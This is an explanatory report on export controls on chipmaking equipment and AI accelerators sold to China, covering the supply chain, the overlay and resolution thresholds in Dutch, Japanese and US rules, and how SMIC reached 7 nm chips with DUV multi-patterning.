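# Chipmaking export controls on China: the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the sale of AI accelerators

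## How an AI chip is made and which countries supply each step

Export controls on chipmaking are government rules on who abroad may buy advanced chips, the machines that make them, and maintenance for those machines. Since 2018 the United States and, to differing degrees, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea have limited what China can buy. The dispute centres on AI chips such as Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend 950. These chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models.

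These governments have leverage because so few companies can do the work. Five toolmakers sell an estimated 80 to 85% of the world's chipmaking equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. That estimate comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), in which the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated sales to China. The committee had access to the toolmakers' own sales data, and it argues for much wider controls. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the whole equipment market at $136.2 billion that year, of which ASML took $27.5 billion.

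### From a design to a tested wafer

The first step in making an accelerator is design. Nvidia and AMD design their chips but own no chip factories, or fabs, so they pay a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others, to produce them. Designers depend on specialised software, and US firms supplied 96% of it around 2021, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide to a supply-chain database at Georgetown University. Lin still thought design would be harder to control than machinery in the long run, because software and intellectual property cross borders more easily than machines do.

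The foundry starts with a wafer, a disk of silicon 300 mm across, and builds the circuit on it one layer at a time. For each layer, a deposition machine coats the wafer with a very thin film. A machine called a track then spreads photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically under light, over the film. In the lithography step, a scanner projects the layer's pattern from a master plate, the photomask, onto the resist, repeating it many times across the wafer. The track washes away the soluble part of the resist, an etching machine cuts into the uncovered film, and a cleaning machine strips off the remaining resist. Polishing flattens the surface for the next layer. The foundry repeats this cycle dozens of times, and making a single chip requires over a hundred different pieces of equipment.

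American companies lead in most of these steps. According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre behind the database, they had 61% of sales of deposition tools and 59% of sales of dry etching tools in 2024. Japan is strongest in the steps that involve photoresist. Its companies Tokyo Electron and Screen made 96% of the tracks for advanced lithography around 2021, and its chemical companies, such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, make most of the photoresist.

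CSET's market shares are based on the revenue that toolmakers report, so they indicate who sells the most but are a poor guide to who can do the finest work. Chinese firms had 7% of all deposition sales in 2024 but less than 1% in atomic layer deposition, which builds films atom by atom and is needed for the most advanced chips.

Between steps, inspection machines check the wafer for particles, misplaced patterns and films of the wrong thickness. Without them, chipmakers would find a fault in an early layer only in the finished chip, months later. KLA specialises in these machines, with some competition from Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron.

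When the wafer is finished, the fab tests it, and a saw cuts it into dies, small rectangles of silicon that each hold one copy of the circuit. The share of dies that work is the yield. Defects fall roughly at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If 80% of 400-square-millimetre dies have no defects, only 64% of 800-square-millimetre dies will, because both halves must be free of defects. Accelerators use some of the largest dies in the industry, up to a practical limit of about 850 square millimetres, so they are unusually sensitive to a foundry's defect rate. The research group Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei cut its logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres when it began relying more on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

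### DUV and EUV

How fine a chip's circuits can be depends most on lithography, and in particular on the wavelength of light it uses. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, a technique called immersion lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light, a wavelength about fourteen times shorter. Air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors.

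Where an EUV scanner could print a chip layer in one pass, a fab with only DUV scanners must often build it through several coarser rounds of printing, deposition and etching. This method, called multi-patterning, takes longer, costs more and makes defects more likely. Even so, the House Select Committee says ASML's best immersion DUV scanners can produce chips at 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm, though probably at reduced yield. These figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology, or process nodes, and do not measure any part of the chip. A ban on EUV alone therefore makes advanced chips expensive for China to produce but does not prevent their production.

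ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, and none may go to China. The newest model costs $350 million and weighs 150 tonnes, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. ASML's one established rival in immersion DUV is Nikon of Japan, which had about 9% of the market around 2021. Nikon seems to have lost most of that share since then. An analysis by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quoted on the news site Slashdot in July 2026, puts ASML's share at 98.7%.

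Shares by country leave out the toolmakers' own suppliers. ASML buys its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that without them it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Another German firm, TRUMPF, supplies the lasers for EUV scanners. Germany could therefore stop ASML's production of scanners, even though no German company makes them.

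### Memory and packaging

An accelerator's logic die does the arithmetic but can store little data, so the billions of numbers that make up an AI model, called its weights, have to be kept in memory close by. The accelerator reads the weights repeatedly while generating an answer, and if they arrive too slowly, its arithmetic units sit idle. To deliver them faster, manufacturers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed right beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of short wires.

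South Korea dominates the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix had held 64% a year earlier, so the balance between the two Korean firms is shifting, but South Korea's overall lead is holding. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had reached 10% of the market for DRAM, the general type of memory from which HBM is built, but it does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking.

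Packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM stacks. Conventional packages cannot hold enough wires to connect them, so TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries dense wiring. TSMC calls this process CoWoS. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM this way.

HBM is much scarcer than leading-edge logic wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the purchases of four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon). They used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones and PCs took most of the rest. But they consumed nearly all the HBM made in the second half of 2025, and HBM rose from about half of an accelerator's component cost at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025. Designers can get more logic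 wafers by outbidding phone makers, but more HBM requires new production lines, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. HBM is currently the accelerator component that a buyer shut out of the market would find hardest to replace.

The table lists the leading suppliers and their latest available shares of world sales. The foundry figures come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) and cover all types of chips. TSMC's position is stronger in accelerators alone, because it makes the logic wafers for all four American designers.

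| Step | Leading suppliers | Share of world sales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | US firms | US 96% (about 2021) | Lin |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US) | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% (2024) | CSET |
| Resist coating | Tokyo Electron, Screen (Japan) | Japan 96% (about 2021) | Lin |
| Advanced photomasks | Japanese and US firms | Japan 53%, US 40%, Taiwan 7% (about 2021) | Lin |
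| Lithography, all types | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon, Canon (Japan) | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% (2024) | CSET |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% (2024) | CSET |
| Polishing | Applied Materials (US), Hwatsing (China) | US 60% (2024) | CSET |
| Inspection | KLA (US) | No comparable figure | House Select Committee |
| Foundry work | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% (second quarter of 2026) | TrendForce |
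| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (second quarter of 2026) | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | For the tools: US 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% (2024) | CSET |

### Why the machines need constant servicing

A fab that has bought a machine still depends on its maker. According to Asia Times, a modern immersion scanner processes around 330 wafers an hour, with two wafer stages moving quickly under the lens to an accuracy finer than a nanometre. Its optics, sensors and motors must be continually calibrated against each other to stay synchronised. Removing a stage without the factory's calibration may ruin an alignment that field engineers cannot easily restore, and dismantling a scanner can let in particles or cause its measuring instruments to drift. Fixing these problems requires the vendor's software keys.

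Every layer of a chip passes through lithography, so a stopped scanner soon holds up the whole production line. ASML's supplier TRUMPF therefore keeps spare parts and tools on site, offers ASML's engineers telephone support within 30 minutes, and can deliver parts to ASML 365 days a year.

For export policy, servicing means maintenance, spare parts, software and calibration after the sale. It is a growing business because revenue from it rises with the number of machines in use, as Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* notes. ASML may carry out basic maintenance in China but may not make upgrades that would raise a machine's performance beyond narrow limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Chinese fabs have instead turned to other suppliers for wafer stages, optical parts and sensors, which somewhat weakens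 any ban on servicing. A wider Dutch ban on cooperation would probably hurt Chinese companies, as Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) expected, but how soon the machines failed would depend on each fab's stock of parts and the skill of its outside engineers.

### Withholding chips, capacity or machines

A government can refuse to sell another country finished accelerators. It can also deny that country's chip designers the foundry capacity and memory needed to produce their own, or deny its fabs the machines needed to make chips at home. These restrictions differ greatly in how soon they cause harm and how long the harm lasts.

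A ban on finished chips takes effect with the next shipment. Data centres that were counting on the chips cannot grow as planned, though their existing accelerators keep running. The effect lasts until the government lifts the ban, which takes a single decision, or until smugglers or domestic producers replace the lost supply. The ban does not reduce the target country's capacity to make chips.

Controls on foundry capacity and memory take effect more slowly, because parts are already in production and buyers stockpile. Epoch AI puts the time from starting a wafer to finishing a chip at five months, and stockpiles can add far more. Before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had built up more than 10 million foreign stacks, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in that month alone. Epoch AI expects this reserve to run out in 2026,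 so the controls would take up to two years to have their full effect. That effect should then weaken as Chinese memory makers expand. On Epoch AI's median estimate, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese producers, and 11 times as much in 2028.

Export controls on chipmaking machines are the slowest to take effect, because a fab that cannot buy more scanners can keep using those it has. Chinese fabs have bought a great many machines. In 2024 they spent $38 billion on the products and services of the five big toolmakers, 39% of those companies' revenue. The House Select Committee writes that without these purchases China's production of advanced chips "would grind to a halt". This seems too strong if only new sales stop, but more plausible if spare parts and servicing stop as well, because that would affect the machines already installed.

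Denying China chipmaking machines takes effect slowly but lasts a long time. Even where another supplier exists, a fab typically takes 6 to 18 months to confirm that a replacement tool performs as well, according to Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply?*. China has no alternative supplier of advanced lithography machines yet. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines of that class until after 2030, and the AI Futures Project expects Chinese immersion scanners at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. China's programme discloses little, so both forecasts could be off by years in either direction.

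### The aim of the controls and the legal means

According to the House Select Committee, the US government aims to impede China's production of advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" means the 16/14 nm generation and anything finer. Washington chose the machines for its broadest bans so that production of older chips, the kind used in cars and appliances, would remain largely unrestricted. The committee's longer-term worry is that China will build a chip industry so complete that its military and economy become resistant to future export restrictions.

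Durable domestic production here means the ability to keep making AI chips without foreign machines, servicing, components or stockpiles. A chip can carry a Chinese brand, or even come from a Chinese fab, without meeting this standard. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. A chip that SMIC makes on ASML scanners, with spare parts from ASML, comes closer to the standard but still depends on foreign machines and parts.

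The basic legal tool is the export licence, a government's permission to send a specified item to a specified buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on most of these licences. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign persons, including companies and institutions, that are subject to specific licence requirements (BIS, *Entity List*). The legal ground for listing an organisation is a reasonable belief that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a "significant risk" of becoming involved in them.

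Suppliers can still sell to a company on the Entity List if BIS grants them a licence. SMIC has been on the list since December 2020, and BIS can judge most applications to supply it case by case. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision.

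US law can also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), certain foreign-made goods need a US licence if they were produced using US technology. The rule is very broad for chipmaking tools, because practically every complex machine contains a chip made with American technology or software. But the US has exempted 33 countries from the version of the rule that covers these tools, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have both issued their own controls.

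A country-wide control restricts exports to every buyer in a country, while an entity-based control applies only to named firms or factories. Under an entity-based control, a toolmaker may sell an unlisted Chinese fab the same scanner it must refuse to a listed one. The House Select Committee objects that the buyer can then pass the machine on, or use it to make chips with finer features than regulators thought possible. A country-wide control blocks these sales, but it also cuts off Chinese producers of ordinary chips. For scanners, it also requires either that the Dutch and Japanese governments agree or that the US government end their exemption.

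## Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools, 2018 to 2025

### The Wassenaar list and the refusal of EUV

In 2018 the Netherlands and Japan did not single out China in their controls on chipmaking tools. They relied on a list shared by the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The members, which include the United States, South Korea and Russia but not China, add items to the list by consensus. Each member then writes the list into its own law, or, for EU countries, adopts it through an annex to the EU's dual-use regulation. Each member decides for itself which exports to license.

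For lithography, the list covered scanners that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes all EUV scanners, and scanners able to print features of 45 nm or less. The list calculated feature size by multiplying the wavelength by 0.35 and dividing the result by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. ASML's DUV immersion scanners use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, so the formula gave 50 nm and the list did not cover them. ASML therefore needed a Dutch licence to sell China an EUV scanner, but not an immersion scanner.

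SMIC ordered an EUV scanner in 2018, according to press reports at the time, and the Dutch government let ASML's licence for the sale lapse in 2019 after US officials lobbied against it. The government does not comment on individual licences, so the date and the American role come from those reports. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP found that the Netherlands still denied EUV machines to the whole Chinese market.

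The Dutch government could refuse export licences for EUV scanners under its existing powers. Governments needed new rules to restrict immersion scanners or the deposition and etching machines used alongside them. Changing the Wassenaar list required Russia's consent, which became very unlikely after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### The US rule of 7 October 2022

BIS imposed controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to export certain machines to China that it considered essential to making advanced chips. It also required a licence for other goods under US jurisdiction if the exporter knew that a Chinese fab would use them to make advanced chips, or that a Chinese toolmaker would use them to build chipmaking machines. It barred Americans and American companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, which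 stopped US toolmakers from servicing machines in fabs that made advanced chips there.

BIS wanted to slow China's military modernisation and limit the Chinese government's ability to commit human rights abuses. It argued that advanced chips help design weapons, and that AI running on them makes military planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It called its method a "scalpel approach" that would leave most commercial trade unaffected.

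A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the tool provisions and replied to 43 public comments in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Many commenters shared the aim but thought the United States would fail if it acted alone. They argued that Chinese fabs could buy similar machines elsewhere and that foreign toolmakers would "design out" American parts to avoid US rules. One commenter pointed out that no allied government had restricted its own citizens from helping Chinese fabs. BIS answered that the security concerns were too urgent to wait, and that it was acting "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption". Wassenaar had not yet adopted the controls, but BIS had support from the two most important governments, the Netherlands and Japan.

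### The understanding of January 2023

After the October rule, Chinese fabs could still buy tools from Tokyo Electron or ASML that American companies could no longer sell them. The United States therefore called on Japan and the Netherlands to take similar steps, as Jiji Press reported in *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington at the end of January 2023.

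None of the governments published the terms of their agreement, so the best evidence of them is what the Netherlands and Japan did next. The Dutch government announced new limits on DUV scanners in March. On 31 March Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a draft rule on 23 types of equipment. According to *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023), by the consultancy Deloitte, Japan's rule followed discussions among the three countries on further restricting exports to China. Japanese officials were less specific, saying they had exchanged views with "allies and like-minded countries" on the security situation, according to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls.

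### Japan's 23 categories

METI issued the final rule on 23 May 2023, and it took effect on 23 July. It required exporters to get permission for 11 types of deposition machine, four lithography items, three types each of cleaning and etching machine, and one type each of heat-treatment and inspection machine (METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023)). The rule also covers software written for using the machines and the technology needed to design or make them.

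For scanners, METI kept the 45 nm limit but changed the constant in the Wassenaar formula from 0.35 to 0.25. This lowered the calculated resolution of an immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 from 50 nm to 36 nm, well below the limit. As a result, every modern immersion scanner from Nikon, Japan's only maker of them, needed an export licence.

During the consultation, CISTEC proposed narrowing the rule by adding a condition based on overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern on top of another (*貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見*, 2023). METI did not adopt the proposal in 2023. The Dutch government included an overlay limit in its own rule, so Japan's control on scanners was broader than the Dutch one for the next year.

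### The Dutch order and the overlay thresholds

The Dutch order appeared in the government gazette on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September (Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023)). It covers far fewer kinds of machine than Japan's because Dutch companies make fewer kinds. The first version listed scanners, two types of deposition machine, machines for growing crystalline layers of silicon, the thin membranes that protect EUV photomasks, and equipment for making those membranes. The deposition entries affected ASM, a Dutch toolmaker separate from ASML. The order also covers specially designed parts, software, and technology for the listed machines.

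A DUV scanner needed a licence if it could print features of 45 nm or less, calculated with the same formula Japan uses, and had an overlay (the error in aligning one layer with another) of 1.50 nm or less. The resolution limit covered immersion scanners but not the older "dry" type, which has no water under the lens. The best dry scanners have a numerical aperture of 0.93, for which the formula gives 52 nm.

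Overlay matters because of multi-patterning, in which each exposure has to fit between the lines of the previous ones. Misplaced lines may touch or leave gaps, causing the die to fail. A scanner with better overlay can therefore make finer chips at a higher yield, even if its light and lens are no better. The Dutch order uses "dedicated chuck overlay", the accuracy achieved when the same scanner prints both patterns. The limit applies to the machine's specification, not to the accuracy a skilled fab can achieve with it.

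According to van Gerven's *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, ASML confirmed that it would need licences for the NXT:2000i and later models. Van Gerven expected the government to refuse applications for Chinese customers. The order allows the minister to withdraw a licence on foreign and security policy grounds. In January 2024 ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked its licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China.

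The next models down, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, needed no Dutch licence at first, but BIS restricted them in October 2023 by requiring ASML to get American permission to ship them to advanced Chinese fabs. US export law usually covers a foreign-made machine only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. BIS reduced that threshold to zero for immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, if the buyer would use them to make advanced logic chips. The change did not apply if the exporting country already controlled the same scanners.

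The Dutch government took over this control on 7 September 2024, when it extended its own order to the same range (Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024)). From then on, ASML applied to the Dutch government for export licences instead of the US government.

| Scanner | ASML models | Dutch licence required | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
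| EUV | All | Already in 2018 | Refused to all buyers |
| Immersion, overlay up to 1.50 nm | NXT:2000i and later | From 1 September 2023 | Refusal expected for all buyers |
| Immersion, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i | From 7 September 2024 | Refused to particular companies |
| Immersion with a looser overlay, and dry scanners | Older immersion models, all dry models | No | No Dutch licence needed |

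The Government of the Netherlands stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would judge each licence application separately. In practice, a Chinese company that officials do not regard as a risk can still buy an NXT:1980i, so the House Select Committee wants a country-wide ban on the older immersion models too.

### Why neither government named China

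The Dutch order applies to every destination outside the EU, and the Japanese rule to every country. The Dutch government called its approach "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). BIS, by contrast, names China's military plans as the reason for its rules.

EU law allows a member state to add goods to its national control list for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Dutch minister relied on public security. In her explanatory note, she argued that advanced chips can contribute to high-grade weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction, and that officials must be able to check beforehand who will use the machines and for what. She also mentioned other long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies, but did not describe them. She thought the Netherlands had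 an extra responsibility because of its unique position in the field.

METI gave similar reasons. It wanted to prevent military use of the machines and complement the Wassenaar list, and it had considered "the latest export control developments" in other countries concerned. The last phrase refers to the American rules indirectly, as a Japanese official text is likely to do.

Both governments treat countries differently when they issue licences. Jiji Press reported that Japanese exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but need individual permission for each sale to China. The Dutch trade magazine Computable wrote that the Dutch measure was in practice aimed mainly at exports to China and followed American policy.

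Neither government explained in detail why its text did not name China. A list that names no country suits legal systems that control goods by their technical features, and it lets officials approve harmless sales to China without changing the law. Leaving China out was probably also meant to make the rules easier for Beijing to overlook, but if so, it had little effect. Japan's rule still triggered a backlash from China, according to a news report on Nordot, and Beijing announced limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in apparent retaliation for the American controls.

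American pressure best explains the timing. Both governments announced their rules within about two months of the January understanding, after years of restricting only EUV. Domestic industry had more influence on the details. The Dutch government consulted the companies when preparing its 2024 extension, and put it into force one day after publication to spare them "considerable disadvantages". The minister said she had drafted the first order as precisely as possible to avoid unnecessary disruption to chip production.

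The Dutch government also presented the burden on companies as small. It expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that, and estimated the one-off cost to companies at €188,000 to €334,000. These figures cover only paperwork, not the sales ASML would lose if the government refused a licence. A single immersion scanner costs tens of millions of euros.

### The lists converge in September 2024

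In the system's first year, the Japanese and Dutch controls had obvious mismatches. For example, a Nikon immersion scanner with an overlay of 3 nm needed a Japanese licence, while a comparable ASML machine needed no Dutch one. From 8 September 2024, one day after the Dutch extension, METI limited its scanner control to machines with an overlay of 2.4 nm or less, the same upper limit as the Dutch. It gave "a level playing field" as its reason (METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024)). METI thereby adopted a proposal that CISTEC had made the year before.

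Officials had clearly compared their texts in detail. That week, both governments widened their controls on a type of atomic layer deposition by lowering the same temperature limit from 45 °C to 30 °C. METI also added machines that deposit cobalt by electroless plating, which needs no electric current. BIS had added the same machines in October 2023, after a commenter pointed out that toolmakers could use this method to get round its rule on electroplating. On 6 September that week, BIS published new controls under a title describing them as consistent with those of "international partners".

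These changes brought the three governments closer to agreement on which machines to control, but left open which buyers to refuse and what to do about machines already in China.

### The US rule of 2 December 2024 and its exemption

By late 2024 BIS had concluded that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology. It responded on 2 December by issuing two new versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule and restricting high-bandwidth memory (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024)).

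One version is country-wide and covers the most specialised machines for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they are going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The other is entity-based and covers a broader range of chipmaking equipment, but only when the transaction involves a company that BIS has marked on the Entity List with "Footnote 5", a label for firms that may help China make advanced chips.

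Both versions apply to almost every machine they list. BIS presumes that every chip comes from a fab with at least one relevant American tool, so it tells exporters to treat any listed machine that contains a chip as covered. Companies had to comply by 31 December.

Most of these requirements do not apply to 33 exempt countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. BIS said it exempted them because they belong to multilateral control regimes and have the legal authority to control the machines themselves. The exemption from the country-wide version of the requirements depends on where the exporter is located, and it does not cover subsidiaries of Chinese companies. If Tokyo Electron ships a listed machine to China from Japan, it needs only a Japanese licence. A Japanese company that ships the same machine from a plant in Malaysia needs an American licence, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls.

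The exemption avoided a legal conflict with two allies, but the threat remained because BIS could withdraw it. Six weeks later, the Dutch government widened its own list. The new order, published on 15 January 2025 and effective from 1 April, added inspection machines that detect defects of 21 nm or smaller, instruments that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, and several more deposition and cleaning machines (Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025)). It also added software that optimises patterns for DUV photomasks, and equipment that raises the output of a controlled scanner by 1% or more. Without this last control, China could have increased its production by upgrading scanners it already owned. The government attributed the changes to "the latest technological insights", though the timing suggests that the American rule played a part.

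Part of the Dutch list became EU law on 15 November 2025. The European Commission added DUV scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less to the EU's common control list, so every member state now has to require a licence to export them. The controls on scanners with an overlay from 1.50 to 2.40 nm, the inspection machines and the output upgrades remained purely Dutch (Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025)).

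### The same machine from three sellers

A hypothetical sale illustrates the remaining differences. Suppose a SMIC fab making 7 nm chips wants a deposition machine that is useful for both old and new chips. Applied Materials offers one from the United States, ASM one from the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron one from Japan. None of the three governments has put such machines on a country-wide list, because the machines also make ordinary chips.

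Applied Materials needs a US licence for two separate reasons: SMIC is on the Entity List, and the fab makes advanced chips. The machine ASM and Tokyo Electron sell is not on their governments' control lists, so the buyer's identity does not normally trigger a licence requirement, and the 33-country exemption frees them from the American rule. The House Select Committee notes that both governments restrict some specified tools for particular end users, but it found no ally that controls all tools and services for listed companies, as the United States does.

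Now suppose that SMIC places the order through a new subsidiary. Until September 2025, the Entity List did not cover a company merely because a listed company owned it. BIS instead warned sellers to look for signs of a connection, such as shared managers, an order for equipment originally customised for a listed firm, or a building physically joined to an advanced fab. BIS then extended the list to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, but suspended this rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Even without the rule, Applied Materials would need a licence if it knew that the subsidiary made advanced chips. The subsidiary's ownership makes no difference to ASM and Tokyo Electron, because they need no licence to sell the machine.

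The rules for components follow the same pattern. Applied Materials needs a licence to send SMIC a replacement part for a machine it sold years ago. Since December 2024 the same has applied to the digital keys that unlock a machine's software, which BIS treats like the software itself. The Dutch order covers specially designed parts only for the machines on its list, so ASM can send parts for this one. The American rules also restrict parts that Chinese toolmakers need to build their own machines. The committee wants the United States and its allies to restrict such components much more broadly.

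American controls differ most from Dutch and Japanese ones on servicing. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even when their governments would no longer allow them to sell the same machine. The American ban applies to people as well as products, so in principle it could also have stopped an American engineer employed by Tokyo Electron. BIS relaxed it in 2023 so that Americans could keep working for companies based in closely allied countries.

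The Dutch government already has much of the power it would need to stop ASML from servicing listed scanners such as the NXT:1980i in China. Its order covers parts, software and the technology needed for "use", which in EU export law includes maintenance and repair. ASML therefore continues to service these scanners largely because of how the government applies its existing rules. For the general deposition machine, the government would first have to write a new rule.

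American toolmakers have complained about this imbalance since 2022, and in 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill to end it. The committee found that foreign toolmakers' revenue from restricted Chinese companies rose substantially as the United States tightened its controls on American firms.

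## How Chinese factories reached 7-nanometre chips without the newest tools, 2020 to 2025

SMIC had no EUV scanner when the United States put it on the Entity List in December 2020, and it has not been able to buy one since. It still began shipping 7 nm chips in 2022, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis. By late 2025 SMIC was making a denser version for Huawei's best phones.

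Chinese factories reached 7 nm by using multi-patterning on DUV immersion scanners, a method that other chipmakers had already worked out. TSMC introduced EUV only with N7+, a later version of its 7 nm process. Intel had also prepared to make 7 nm chips without EUV. Mark Bohr, who led its research on 7 nm, called the process "doable in my opinion without EUV", according to eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*.

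### What one exposure can print

The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows from an optical rule, the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The factor k1 covers everything except the light and the lens, such as resist quality. ASML gives the physical lower limit of k1 as 0.25, and METI wrote the same constant into Japan's control list. Values below 0.3 are too difficult or expensive for common use, according to Newport's *Deep UV Photolithography*.

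| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 42.9 nm |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 12.3 nm |
| EUV, newest | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 7.4 nm |

The working limit for immersion lies between the two columns. SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law* puts it at 38 nm, and Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* at 40 nm. One exposure can therefore draw lines no closer than about 76 to 80 nm apart. A 7 nm-class chip needs its finest wires about 40 nm apart and its fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry current through the transistors, 30 to 34 nm apart. In theory, an EUV scanner can print either pattern in one exposure, but an immersion scanner cannot.

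### Making two lines out of one, then four

The simplest solution is to print the layer twice, which engineers call litho-etch-litho-etch. The designer splits the layer between two masks, each holding every other line. The scanner prints the first set of lines 80 nm apart, and an etching machine cuts them into a hard film on the wafer. The track then applies fresh resist, the scanner prints the second set in the gaps, and a second etch cuts them into the same film, leaving the lines 40 nm apart.

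The difficulty is aligning the exposures. If lines and gaps should each be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 2.4 nm off, the upper overlay limit in the Dutch and Japanese lists, the gaps alternate between 17.6 and 22.4 nm. An error of 1.5 nm, the stricter Dutch limit, gives gaps of 18.5 and 21.5 nm. Splitting the layer over three masks adds another possible alignment error.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids most of this by using the scanner only once for the lines:

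1. The scanner prints lines 80 nm apart, and an etching machine cuts them into a temporary material.
2. A deposition machine covers the lines and the gaps with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from all flat surfaces, so that only upright walls remain on both sides of each line.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line, and the walls are 40 nm apart.
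5. The fab uses the walls as a stencil to cut the layer underneath.

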